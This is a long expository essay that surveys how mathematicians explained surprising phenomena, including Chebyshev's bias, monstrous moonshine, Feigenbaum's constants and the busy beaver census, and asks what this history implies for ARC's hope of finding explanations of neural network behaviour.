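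The ordinary count is only partly settled. In 1962 Stanisław Knapowski and Pál Turán guessed that the remainder-3 primes lead 100 per cent of the time in the long run. *Sums of two squares are strongly biased towards quadratic residues* (2021) recounts how Jerzy Kaczorowski refuted this in the 1990s by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. His refutation no longer needs that assumption, but the best-known figure for how often these primes lead still does. Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated in 1994 that they lead 99.59 per cent of the time, if each doubling of x counts equally. *The centre of mass of the primes* (Mehdi-Nezhad and Rahimi, 2026) states that this result also requires that no equation with whole-number coefficients connects the heights of the zeros.

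The remaining assumption is a presumption of independence. Because it is an assumption that nothing special happens, it is probably hard to prove, for the reason Zagier gave. Mathematicians have had an explanation of the bias for more than a century, and the unproved part concerns only the exact size of the fluctuations around it.

### Monstrous moonshine

Moonshine began with two numbers from subjects that seemed to have nothing to do with each other. One comes from the j-function, which mathematicians use to classify doughnut-shaped surfaces by their shape. It has the expansion

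j = 1/q + 744 + 196884q + 21493760q² + 864299970q³ + …

Gowers's near miss, e^(π√163), comes from the same series, and its distance from a whole number is almost exactly 196884 divided by e^(π√163).

The other number comes from the Monster, a group of about 8 × 10⁵³ symmetries that Bernd Fischer and Robert Griess predicted in 1973. It is one of the finite simple groups, which combine to form all finite groups. The Monster can act on spaces of various dimensions, and these actions have basic building blocks. The smallest is the trivial action on a one-dimensional space, which moves nothing, and the next smallest has 196,883 dimensions.

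In 1978 John McKay noticed that 196884 = 196883 + 1. This alone could easily have been luck, given how many pairs of large numbers mathematicians have seen. But John Thompson found that the next coefficients also break up into dimensions of the Monster's building blocks:

21493760 = 21296876 + 196883 + 1

864299970 = 842609326 + 21296876 + 2 × 196883 + 2 × 1

Using each of the three smallest dimensions at most twice gives 27 sums, so the chance that one of them equals a given number near 21 million is about one in 800,000, or 20 bits. The same calculation for the next coefficient, with four dimensions and 81 sums, gives 23 bits. McKay's match, which was within 1, adds 16 bits, for a total of nearly 60. Even a very wide search would be unlikely to produce all three matches by luck.

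Thompson suggested that the Monster acts on an infinite-dimensional space made of layers, whose dimensions are the coefficients of j (without the 744). This was not yet an explanation, because the Monster can act trivially on layers of any dimensions. So Thompson proposed a stricter test, which was to take each symmetry in the Monster and compute a number called its trace on every layer. The traces for each symmetry form a new series. In 1979, John Conway and Simon Norton worked out what these series should be and conjectured that each is a function of the same rare kind as j. They called the subject "monstrous moonshine", partly because it sounded absurd.

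Oliver Atkin, Paul Fong and Stephen Smith then showed by computer calculation that a suitable layered space exists, without constructing one. Igor Frenkel, James Lepowsky and Arne Meurman built one in 1984 with methods related to string theory. In physical terms, their space contains the states of a string moving through a folded 24-dimensional space, and each layer contains the states with a particular energy. The Monster is the symmetry group of the whole system.

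This gave a reason why j should appear. A looped string that moves through time and returns to where it began traces out a doughnut-shaped surface. Adding up all the string's states must give a result that depends on the shape of the doughnut but not on where one cuts it open, and j is the basic function with that property. Richard Borcherds proved the full conjecture in 1992. He built another algebraic structure from the same space and used it to derive equations by which the first few coefficients of each series determine all the others. He then checked those few against Conway and Norton's list. The check proved that the series matched but did not explain why they were all of the rare kind, and in 1997 Chris Cummins and Terry Gannon replaced it with a general argument.

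### Feigenbaum's constants

The rule x → rx(1 − x) is a simple model of a population that grows until it runs short of food. At low values of r, repeating the rule brings x to a single value. At r = 3, x starts to alternate between two values. It starts to cycle through four values at about r = 3.4495, eight at 3.5441, sixteen at 3.5644 and thirty-two at 3.5688. The doublings continue, closer and closer together, up to about r = 3.5699, where chaos begins. The gaps between the first five doublings are 0.4495, 0.0946, 0.0203 and 0.0044, so each gap is between four and five times as large as the next.

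Mitchell Feigenbaum studied this in 1975 at Los Alamos with a programmable pocket calculator. To save time on the slow machine, he tried to guess where the next doubling would come, and he noticed that the gaps between doublings shrink by a constant factor of about 4.669. He then tried a rule based on the sine function and got 4.669 again, though there is no obvious reason in the two formulas for them to share this number.

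His explanation was that two steps of such a rule, seen under a magnifying glass, look like one step of a similar rule. A crude version needs only school algebra. If we write the rule as f(x) = 1 − ax², which is the same model in different coordinates, then two steps give

f(f(x)) = 1 − a + 2a²x² − a³x⁴

Near x = 0 the last term is tiny, so drop it. Now rescale x so that the value at 0 is 1 again. The result is 1 − a′x², with

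a′ = 2a²(a − 1)

Two steps with parameter a therefore resemble one step with parameter a′, so the pattern of doublings repeats itself on smaller and smaller scales. It ends where a′ = a, at a = (1 + √3)/2 ≈ 1.366. Near there, a small change in a produces a change in a′ that is 6a² − 4a = 4 + √3 ≈ 5.73 times as large, so each gap should be about 5.73 times as large as the next.

The true endpoint is 1.401 and the true factor is 4.669, so this estimate of the factor is 23 per cent too high. But it explains why different formulas give the same number. Repeated magnification removes everything about the rule except the fact that it has an ordinary rounded peak. (Flatter peaks, such as that of 1 − ax⁴, give a different constant.) Feigenbaum put back the terms that the crude version drops, by looking for a function g that is unchanged by doubling and magnifying:

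g(x) = −αg(g(x/α)), with α ≈ 2.503

This gave him accurate values for both constants. Oscar Lanford proved the central claims in 1982, using a computer to keep strict bounds on every rounding error.

### Surprises from early computers

Feigenbaum studied one of the simplest rules that becomes chaotic, which no doubt helped. The simplex method is closer to a neural network in that people adopted it for its results. George Dantzig invented it in 1947 for problems such as finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of requirements. The acceptable diets form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the method moves along the edges from corner to corner, reaching a cheaper diet each time. In practice it usually needs only a few times as many steps as there are requirements. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built a distorted n-dimensional cube on which a standard version of the method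 visits all 2ⁿ corners.

Karl-Heinz Borgwardt in 1982 and Stephen Smale in 1983 proved that versions of the simplex method need few steps on average when the problems are random. Real problems aren't random, so these theorems gave only a heuristic reason for the method's speed in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng came closer in 2001, when they showed that even the worst problem becomes easy on average after small random changes to its numbers. This explanation took half a century to find, although the method has a short description and many people had a commercial interest in it.

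Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and the programmer Mary Tsingou simulated a chain of up to 64 masses joined by slightly nonlinear springs. They put all the energy into the slowest wave and expected it to spread evenly over the others. Instead it moved among a few waves, and eventually nearly all of it returned to the first. In 1965 Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal showed that long waves in the chain approximately obey an equation for waves in shallow water, whose solutions contain pulses that pass through each other undamaged. In their account, the energy returns because at certain times the pulses line up again almost as they began. Mathematicians have since proved parts of this account.

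Langton's ant, devised by Chris Langton, is the unexplained case. An ant starts on an infinite grid of white squares. At each step it turns right if its square is white and left if it is black, changes the square's colour, and moves forward one square. For about 10,000 steps its track looks disordered. Then it starts repeating a cycle of 104 steps, which carries it away diagonally forever. People have tried many other starting patterns with finitely many black squares, and the ant has always ended up in this cycle, but whether it must always do so still seems to be an open question.

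We can partly explain why the highway appears. Theorems show that an ant on a highway into empty space can never leave it, and that the ant's track can't stay within any bounded region. If the ant keeps producing new local patterns, one would expect it to start a highway eventually. But this doesn't explain why it takes about 10,000 steps rather than a hundred or a trillion. Running the ant proves that the highway appears on the blank grid but doesn't explain why, just as checking all 256 settings proved what ARC's small circuit does without explaining it.

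### How long conjectures stay open

Eight famous cases are a poor basis for statistics, and the larger collections record only how long conjectures wait for a proof. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, could date 144 of the conjectures on Wikipedia's list, of which mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012. The simplest model that fits gives each open conjecture a 1 per cent chance of being settled in any year, which implies an average wait of 100 years. Three other kinds of curve fitted about as well. Hisano and Sornette concluded that there were too few data, and that the profession had grown too much, to support firm conclusions.

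Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports a similar exercise by the research group AI Impacts. The group collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. It used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. A conjecture still open in 2020 counts as having lasted at least until then. The fitted curve has a half-life of 117 years, so about half of all conjectures would still be open after that time. If conjectures are resolved at a constant rate, this half-life means an average wait of 169 years, compared with Hisano and Sornette's average of 100.

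*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures settled since 1960, including one by Frank Adams that took 8 years and one by Percy Heawood that took 78. A list of settled conjectures can't include problems that nobody has solved, so it would make the waits look shorter than they are.

Even the better estimates are poor guides to single problems. Hisano and Sornette put the chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024 at 41 per cent, and no one did. They got that figure by applying a rate of 1 per cent a year from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But the problem was still open when they wrote, and at a constant rate the earlier years don't matter, so the chance for the remaining twelve years was only about 11 per cent.

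None of these figures bears directly on Christiano's bet, because people usually have a reason to believe a conjecture before they can prove it. An explanation can therefore come quickly even when the proof takes a long time. In the five rows of the table above that have all three dates, the reason came between 6 and 108 years before the proof.

### Which surprises people record

The more serious problem is that a phenomenon is more likely to become famous if someone has explained it. Suppose mathematicians notice 1,000 oddities and explain 500. They publish all 500, but only 10 of the others, because there is little to write about an oddity no one can explain. Someone reading the literature would conclude that mathematicians explain 98 per cent of the oddities they notice, when they explain only half.

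Hisano and Sornette think their list has too few conjectures that people settled within a few years or decades, since mostly the ones that are hard to settle become famous. Bergal adds that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it. Collections of famous problems therefore favour those that took a long time to solve but were eventually solved. They are weak evidence about how often a surprise is trivial to explain, and weaker evidence about how often nobody ever explains it.

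Some oddities go unnoticed. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so if the last digits of consecutive primes were unrelated, about a quarter of the steps from one prime to the next would keep the last digit. Of the 42 steps between 7 and 199, only two do (139 to 149 and 181 to 191). Much of the shortfall is because a repeat requires a gap of at least 10. But repeats are still less common than expected among large primes, where gaps are wider. Among the first hundred million primes, only 18.5 per cent of those ending in 1 are followed by another ending in 1. Placing primes at random among numbers with the permitted last digits, at the same density, would give about 20.5 per cent.

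Anyone with a table of primes could have seen this in Gauss's time. Avner Ash and three colleagues published counts and an approximate formula in 2011, and Robert Lemke Oliver and Kannan Soundararajan made the effect famous in 2016. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan derived its size from Hardy and Littlewood's 1923 conjecture about patterns of primes, which would also imply that there are infinitely many twin primes. The generalised Riemann hypothesis isn't known to imply that conjecture, so a proof is still a long way off. The case favours Christiano on explanation, because an explanation was available about as soon as anybody looked for one. It also suggests that there are plenty of other easily observed surprises that nobody has tried to explain.

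Mathematicians also prefer questions that look likely to yield results. Chebyshev compared primes by their remainders because such comparisons already had a theory. A mathematician who finds the output of a complicated rule puzzling can switch to a simpler rule, and the first one won't count as a failure of mathematics. ARC can't substitute a simpler network for one that a company already uses.

Physicists and engineers arguably choose their problems less freely than mathematicians do. Fermi's group wanted to understand how heat spreads, and users of the simplex method wanted cheap diets and efficient transport. Both groups eventually got explanations. Such cases are the most useful part of the record for Christiano, but there are few of them, and people chose these two for this kind of discussion because they turned out well.

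### What "not much harder" measures

The findability claim compares two costs, and the comparison depends heavily on how one counts them. For Chebyshev's bias, one can try three measures.

The explanation took up to 65 years, and the proof of his weighted claim took 173. But for most of those years few people were working on the question, and the profession was small. If the number of mathematicians has grown by about 2 per cent a year, as Hisano and Sornette's figures for conjectures and population suggest, mathematicians did as much work in the ten years around 2000 as the smaller profession of 1850 would have done in 200.

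Human effort is closer to what the bet is about. Someone with a list of primes can sort the 1,228 odd ones up to 10,000 into two columns in an afternoon. Explaining the bias takes perhaps another afternoon for someone who already knows Riemann's theory of primes. Developing that theory took far more effort, but it explains many other things too, so it isn't obvious how much of that effort to count toward explaining the bias. The proof took several generations of work and then an AI system.

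The explanation is a paragraph long, while Alpöge's version of the proof came to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, according to Rubinstein in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines, some 220 times fewer. The length of the first argument anyone finds can therefore be a very poor guide to how long the argument has to be. *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (Lamzouri, 2026) gives a smaller example from September. Claude had proved a result about the zeros of Riemann's function with a technically intricate proof whose main mechanism was hard to see, and Lamzouri found a shorter one that was easier to understand.

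A short proof can also be unclear. Rubinstein's working guide for readers was 265 pages long on 22 November and still reduced the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Tao (2026) announced three results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and listed them in order of how "digested" they were. The first, about fluid flow, already had a human-readable proof.

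So the bias was about as easy to explain as to find, judging by the length of the heuristic argument, but vastly harder to explain if a proof is required. ARC needs to compare the computing power that found a network with the computing power that would find the explanation. The nearest historical equivalent is people's effort, which nobody recorded.

Moonshine looks like a worse case. McKay's sum takes a few seconds, while its explanation took six years and its proof fourteen, and both needed new kinds of algebra. But McKay could do the sum only because years of research into finite groups had given other people the Monster's dimensions. If we count that research as part of the work of finding the coincidence, the explanation no longer seems to have taken so much more work. For a neural network, the work of finding the behaviour includes all of the training, so this more generous way of counting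 is also the fairer one. It would be a mistake, though, to change the rule from case to case until each ratio looks small.

### From a page of rules to a trillion parameters

The definitions behind the cases in the table are short. The rule for the ant takes two sentences and Feigenbaum's takes one line. The Monster is huge, but it can be described on a page. A network of a trillion parameters at 16 bits each would fill more than 600 million pages of plain text, and there may be no shorter usable description.

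Mathematicians sometimes produce long explanations. The classification of finite simple groups, which include the Monster, runs to more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred people. At 40 lines to a page, Alpöge's first proof is about 425,000 pages, which is still around 1,600 times shorter than the network. History therefore provides no example of an explanation at the network's scale.

Neural networks also differ in kind from most of the objects in the table, which people invented or singled out because they were simple or beautiful. Gradient descent keeps whatever reduces a network's errors. The historical record can't confirm the view in *Returning to ARC* that networks differ only in complexity, because it contains almost nothing that a blind search selected.

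A defender of the bet has two good replies. The first is that ARC asks only for heuristic reasons, which is less than the proofs mathematicians want. The prime number theorem had a good heuristic explanation 37 years before its proof, and the bias in last digits has a satisfactory one without a proof. The unsolved problems that make mathematics look hard are largely problems of finding proofs. This is right, and it makes the statistics on conjectures much weaker evidence against the bet. It doesn't help with the ant, or with the Hadamard conjecture that worried Matolcsi, where we lack even a heuristic reason.

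The second reply is that people have accepted only explanations they could understand. A machine without this restriction can search many more explanations, including long and ugly ones that no mathematician would consider. Lanford's proof and the calculation by Atkin, Fong and Smith show that such arguments can work even when a person could not carry them out by hand.

But people also found explanations through understanding. Feigenbaum took the idea of repeated magnification from physicists who studied magnets and boiling liquids. Frenkel, Lepowsky and Meurman took ideas from string theory. In each case somebody recognised that a problem resembled one others had already solved, which is much easier when the ideas can be stated in a few sentences. If a search produces a trillion unreadable numbers for one network, little of that result may help explain the next.

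As a substitute, ARC plans to carry the explanation over from one step of training to the next. Two rows of the table slightly support this approach. Feigenbaum followed his phenomenon one doubling at a time and explained it within about a year. McKay compared two finished lists of numbers, with no record of how they could be connected, and it took six years for anyone to explain why they agreed.

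## A survey of very small programs: the busy beaver machines

Famous theorems are a selected sample, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all surprises have an explanation. Since the 1960s, a small group of enthusiasts has been doing something closer to a census. They take every program of a given size, including the boring ones, and try to work out whether it ever stops. In 2024 they finished this work for a set of 181,385,789 programs.

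### Machines with a handful of rules

The programs are Turing machines. A *Turing machine* has an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and a head that sits on one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a few *states*, labelled with letters. For each state and each symbol under the head, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction in which to move one cell, and the next state. The machine *halts* if it reaches a combination for which the table has no rule. Here is an example with three states:

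| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | leave the 1, move left, stay in A |
| B | write 1, move left, go to C | leave the 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | no rule, so halt | leave the 1, move left, go to A |

Every machine starts in state A on a tape full of 0s. This one writes two 1s side by side, then sweeps back and forth over the block of 1s forever, adding another 1 each time it reaches an end.

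The *busy beaver number* BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that eventually halts. Tibor Radó introduced the idea in 1962 as a simple example of something that no program can compute for every n. To find BB(n) for a particular n, somebody has to determine whether each n-state machine halts. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Allen Brady, who settled the fourth in 1983, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the fifth.

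*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration called bbchallenge proved that BB(5) = 47,176,870. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a machine that halts after that many steps, so the collaboration had to show that every machine that runs for longer runs forever. Tristan Stérin started bbchallenge in 2022, and most of its members had no academic post. In spring 2024, a contributor known only as mxdys completed a proof in Coq, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof covers the whole census, and checking it takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

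A five-state table has ten entries, each either blank or one of 20 possible instructions, so there are 21¹⁰, or about 16.7 trillion, possible tables. Most of them differ only in rules that the machine never uses, so the collaboration started from an empty table and filled in an entry only when the running machine reached it. It also skipped mirror images and copies that differ only in the names of the states. This left 181,385,789 machines.

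### How a decider works

To get through so many machines, the collaboration wrote *deciders*, programs that examine a machine and return "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". The first one runs the machine for a while and checks for loops, where the same sequence of states and symbols repeats, either in the same place or shifted along the tape. This check doesn't work for the three-state example, because that machine's sweeps keep getting longer.

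The second decider can handle the example. It keeps track only of what is near the head, which in the simplest version means the state, the symbol under the head, and one neighbour on each side. At the start everything is 0, which we can write as 0 [A0] 0. In state A, the machine writes a 1 and moves right into state B. The new 1 is now the left neighbour, and the old right neighbour is under the head, which gives 1 [B0] ?. The decider has no record of what lies further to the right, so it allows the ? to be any symbol that has dropped out of view on that side, including the 0s that were there at the start. So far this means only 0, and the result is 1 [B0] 0.

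The next two steps give 0 [C1] 1 and then 0 [A0] 1. By now a 1 has also dropped out of view on the right, so the step after that could give either 1 [B1] 0 or 1 [B1] 1. The decider follows both, and returns to earlier views whenever a newly seen symbol adds another possibility.

The decider finds eleven of the 24 conceivable views, and then no new ones. None of the eleven has state C reading a 0, which is the only combination without a rule, so the machine can never halt. Two of them, 1 [B0] 1 and 1 [A0] 1, never occur in the real run and are on the list only because the decider stores so little information. They don't invalidate the proof, because the list only needs to include every view that does occur.

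The machine enters state B only by moving right from a cell that now holds a 1. When it then moves left and switches from B to C, it therefore always lands on a 1. This is both a proof and a good explanation, and the decider found it without hints. For harder machines, the decider can examine more neighbouring cells or record on each cell which states have recently visited it.

### The five-state results

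| Method, in order | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Run the machine briefly and look for loops | 175,373,810 |
| Track only what is near the head | 6,005,142 |
| Assume that a block of symbols seen several times in a row may repeat any number of times | 6,577 |
| Check a ready-made pattern that separates the starting tape from all tapes that lead to halting | 23 |
| Check a more powerful kind of pattern that also keeps a running count | 17 |
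| Run the machine until it halts, for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Write an individual proof | 13 |
| Match the machine to one already settled | 24 |
| Total | 181,385,789 |

The loop decider alone settled 96.7 per cent of the machines, and the first two deciders together left only 6,837 unsettled. Of the 48,379,894 machines that halt, all but 12,459 do so within 130 steps.

The work was less automatic than it looks in the table. For about 8,000 machines, the collaboration had to write the particular settings or pattern that worked into the proof. Contributors found settings for the repeated-block method by searching systematically through block lengths and repeat counts. Some of the ready-made patterns took several weeks of computing to find, mostly by brute force, although checking one is quick. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture has the same division between advice and a verifier, and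 for these machines almost all the effort went into finding the advice.

### The last thirteen machines

Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, had singled out all thirteen remaining machines by 2003, using a program he wrote. Ten of them belong to two families of five, each with its own mechanism, and the other three are unlike any other machine.

Skelet #10 comes closest to an outrageous coincidence. It runs two counters, one at each end of the written tape, and halts if they ever get out of sync. Two unrelated counters would soon do so, but these never do, because both count through the whole numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, each the sum of the two before it). For example, 17 = 13 + 3 + 1. The two counters write these sums in slightly different codes, which hides the connection.

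Skelet #17 was the last machine to be resolved. It keeps a list of whole numbers on its tape and halts only if the first two are zero and all the others are even. The rules for changing the list are complicated, but they are related to Gray code, a way of ordering binary numbers so that each differs from the next in a single digit. Chris Xu proved in a separate paper that the halting pattern never appears, and mxdys found a different proof that takes nearly 7,000 lines of Coq. Christiano's simplest hope is that an explanation need be no longer than the thing it explains. The machine fits in 44 bits, so that hope fails badly here if the explanation has to be this proof. A heuristic argument might be much shorter, but the collaboration needed certainty, so it had no reason to look for one.

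Skelet #1 behaves in a disorderly way for about 5.42 × 10⁵¹ steps. It then repeats a pattern of 8,468,569,863 steps forever, shifting along the tape each time. The loop decider could in principle have shown that it never halts, but a computer running a trillion steps a second would need more than 10³² years to reach the loop. Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki reached it in 2023 by working out rules that compress huge numbers of steps into one, and Maja Kądziołka turned the result into a Coq proof.

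People who understood Skelet #1's rules could skip almost its entire run, even though anyone watching it might have called it computationally irreducible. Their proof has the same gap as the theorems about Langton's ant. It shows that the disorder ends, and roughly when, but doesn't explain why this takes about 10⁵¹ steps rather than a thousand or 10⁵⁰⁰.

### Antihydra

There are about 33 billion six-state machines to consider. In June 2024, shortly before the five-state result became public, mxdys noticed that one of them behaved almost randomly. Another contributor, Racheline, soon worked out its rules. BusyBeaverWiki, the collaboration's online encyclopedia, calls the machine Antihydra, after a similar machine, Hydra.

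In effect, Antihydra starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down when the result isn't whole. It also keeps a score, which starts at 0, goes up by 2 for every even number and goes down by 1 for every odd one:

| Number | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 | 202 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 12 |

The machine halts if the score ever has to go below 0. This would happen only if the odd numbers outnumbered the even ones by more than two to one.

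Suppose even and odd numbers turn up like heads and tails. The score then rises by half a point per number on average. Let p be the probability that it ever drops to one below its current value. With probability ½ the next number is odd, and this happens at once. Otherwise the score goes up by 2 and then has to drop by 3 in all, which has probability p³. So

p = ½ + ½p³

The positive solutions are p = 1 and p = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, and the upward drift rules out p = 1. The probability of ever going below 0 from a score of s is p^(s + 1). People have followed the sequence until the score passed a billion, so Blanchard and colleagues put the remaining probability of halting at about 5 × 10^(−224,394,395).

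Like the 3/4 argument for Collatz, this is not a proof. It would be enough to prove that, at every point in the sequence, at least a third of the numbers so far are even, rather than half, but nobody knows how to rule out a very long run of mostly odd numbers. In *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra*, Brubaker writes that researchers don't expect to find BB(6) soon because the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture.

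The collaboration calls a machine like this a *Cryptid*, meaning that whether it halts seems to be a hard mathematical problem. For every six-state Cryptid but one, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports a probabilistic argument that strongly favors one answer. The exception has an estimated 3/5 chance of ending in a loop and a 2/5 chance of halting. Neither outcome would be a coincidence, so the no-coincidence principle doesn't require a reason for either. But if Antihydra halted, that would be an extraordinary coincidence.

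These machines are therefore hard for people who want proofs, but they don't yet count against ARC, which would accept the heuristic argument. The argument could still be wrong, as the one about sums of cubes was. Blanchard and colleagues point out that poor probabilistic models have given a 100 per cent chance of halting to a machine that provably never halts.

### The six-state machines still undecided

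It can be hard even to show that a six-state machine halts. In June 2025 mxdys found one that halts only after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. This number is a tower of powers, 2 to the 2 to the 2 and so on, whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that numbers this large physically cannot be written out in standard notation. No computer could run the machine to the end, but mxdys worked out the rules by which its tape changes and used them to prove in Coq that it halts. In ARC's terms, this is an extreme case of deducing what a computation does from its structure when sampling would be hopeless.

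Methods developed for five-state machines have also helped with six-state ones. In May 2024, according to BusyBeaverWiki, mxdys ran the five-state deciders on 181,851 undecided six-state machines and settled four-fifths of them. Progress since then has depended on stronger deciders and many individual proofs. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TYBR* (2025), the number of undecided machines fell from 3,571 to 1,326 during 2025. On 30 October 2026 it stood at 608 if each group of equivalent machines is counted once, or 1,303 if every machine is counted separately.

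AI systems have settled some of these machines. The August issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly newsletter, reports that mxdys used a language model to produce proofs for 20 machines, 16 of them from a single family, along with 32 other proofs in Coq. The model also found settings that let existing deciders settle ten more. Counting equivalent machines once, the number of undecided machines fell by almost two-fifths between the end of August and the end of October. The September issue of *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of that month's progress to AI. It also reports that the contributor prurq used GPT-6 and the AI prover Aristotle to solve 21 of the 60 machines left in a neighbouring class with two states and five symbols.

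In early November, Antihydra was still open. Most of the other undecided machines are not Cryptids, and many may just need more work. One of these starts with the pair (a, b) = (1, 2) and repeatedly applies a rule. If a ≥ b, the next pair is (a − b, 4b + 2), and otherwise it is (2a + 1, b − a). The machine halts if a and b are ever equal. They almost certainly never will be, but nobody has proved this or connected the question to a known hard problem.

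### How many machines are hard

The share of machines that need individual attention is tiny, and it doesn't seem to grow much with the number of states. With four states, the first two deciders settle all but two of 858,909 machines, and the third settles those. With five states, 13 machines needed their own proofs, about one in 14 million. For six states, Blanchard and colleagues count about 2,000 individual proofs and 1,214 undecided machines, together roughly one in ten million. The comparison is rough because people have applied stronger deciders and much more computing power to the six-state machines.

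But the hardest machines get harder very quickly as states are added. For every five-state machine, people found a proof of whether it halts within a couple of decades of part-time effort. Antihydra has only one more state. There is a 25-state machine that halts only if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. Some machines with a few hundred states search for a contradiction in the ZFC axioms. If ZFC is consistent, such a machine never halts, but nobody can prove this from those axioms.

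The census is also much better evidence about halting than about surprising behaviour. Most of the machines fall into a loop or stop within 130 steps, and nobody would have asked for an explanation of them. So the 99.996 per cent that the first two deciders settled is not a success rate for explaining surprising behaviour. Calculating that rate would require a count of the machines that do something surprising, which nobody has made.

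A decider may leave the interesting part of a machine's behavior unexplained. The record of one five-state machine's tape, drawn line by line, looks like a fractal. The second decider proves that this machine never halts by noting which states have visited each cell, but the proof doesn't explain the fractal. Other machines count in base 2, base 3, base 3/2 or Fibonacci numbers, and Blanchard and colleagues still list a full description of the five-state counters as future work. The collaboration only needed to know whether each machine halts, so it could stop once it had the answer.

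Some of the odd behaviour may have no reason. By Hilton's counting argument, if a behaviour has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening by luck, about 33 of the 33 billion six-state machines should show it. Someone who found one of those machines without knowing how many others there were would probably look for an explanation.

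## What complexity theory says about searching for explanations

Some of the busy beaver proofs took people years to find, yet a computer can check the whole five-state census in under an hour. Complexity theory studies this gap between finding an answer and checking one. It contains neither a proof nor a general refutation of the findability claim. But if standard cryptographic assumptions are right, some computations have a short explanation that no one could find in practice without knowing how the computation came about. The claim can then hold only for people who have that knowledge.

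### Searching with a fast verifier

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. For an input of 100 bits, n³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that fast algorithms can answer. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a fast algorithm can check, and in coNP if every "no" does. One question in NP is whether some setting of 100 variables makes a given logical formula true, since anyone who has such a setting can plug it in. If no setting works, there may be no proof of this much shorter than a list of failures for all 2¹⁰⁰ settings.

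Suppose ARC had a fast verifier, and good explanations were short. The question "does this network have an explanation of at most n bits that the verifier accepts?" would then be in NP, with the explanation as the certificate. If P = NP, a computer could also find the explanation quickly, one bit at a time. It would check whether some accepted explanation starts with 0, set the first bit to 0 if so and 1 if not, and repeat for each later bit. If P and NP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, some problems in NP have no fast algorithm, though explaining trained networks might not be one of them.

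Even P = NP would not be enough for Christiano's bet. An explanation made of a trillion 16-bit numbers has n = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Training a network with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion words takes roughly 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per word. A search that took n² steps would need about twice as many operations as the training. A search that took n³ steps, which complexity theory still counts as fast, would need more than 30 trillion times as many.

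The logician Kurt Gödel (1956) raised an early version of the question in a letter to John von Neumann. He imagined a machine that takes a formula and a number n and decides whether the formula has a proof n symbols long. Trying every possible string of symbols takes exponentially many steps. If the best machine needed only about n or n² steps, Gödel wrote, it could completely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. They could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no sense in thinking about the problem further. He considered such a fast machine quite possible, partly because people had found ways to reduce the number of steps by that much in other finite problems, and he wondered whether they could do the same for deciding if a number is prime.

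The letter came to light only around 1989. Urquhart writes in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that it can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP problem. Gödel's hope for primes came true in 2002, when Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a fast primality test that never errs, which Brent (2010) describes in *Uncertainty can be Better than Certainty*. Most complexity theorists doubt that Gödel's larger hope will come true.

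In 1973 Leonid Levin described a *universal search* that is, in one formal sense, the best possible search method. It runs every possible program side by side, gives each ℓ-bit program about 2^(−ℓ) of the running time, and passes each output to the verifier. If some ℓ-bit program can find a good explanation in t steps, Levin's search will find one in about 2^ℓ × t steps, plus the time for checking. Theorists can treat the factor 2^ℓ as a constant because it doesn't depend on the size of the problem, but it is about 10³⁰ if the shortest program that finds good explanations is 100 bits long.

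No theorem directly supports the claim that explanations can be found efficiently. In an August talk, *Explaining computational phenomena*, Christiano (2026) presented a formal version of the claim that explanations exist, but relied on the history of mathematics to argue that they might also be "efficiently discoverable".

### Short proofs that are hard to find

Complexity theorists know more about proofs than about explanations in general. One simple proof system, *resolution*, proves that no setting of the variables can satisfy a list of clauses. Its only rule derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". For example, the clauses "A or B", "A or not B" and "not A" contradict each other. The first two give "A", and combining this with "not A" leaves an empty clause, which nothing can satisfy.

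Atserias and Müller (2019) proved in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can reliably find a resolution proof whose length is within any fixed power of the shortest proof's length. Michael Alekhnovich and Alexander Razborov had earlier reached a similar conclusion from a stronger assumption.

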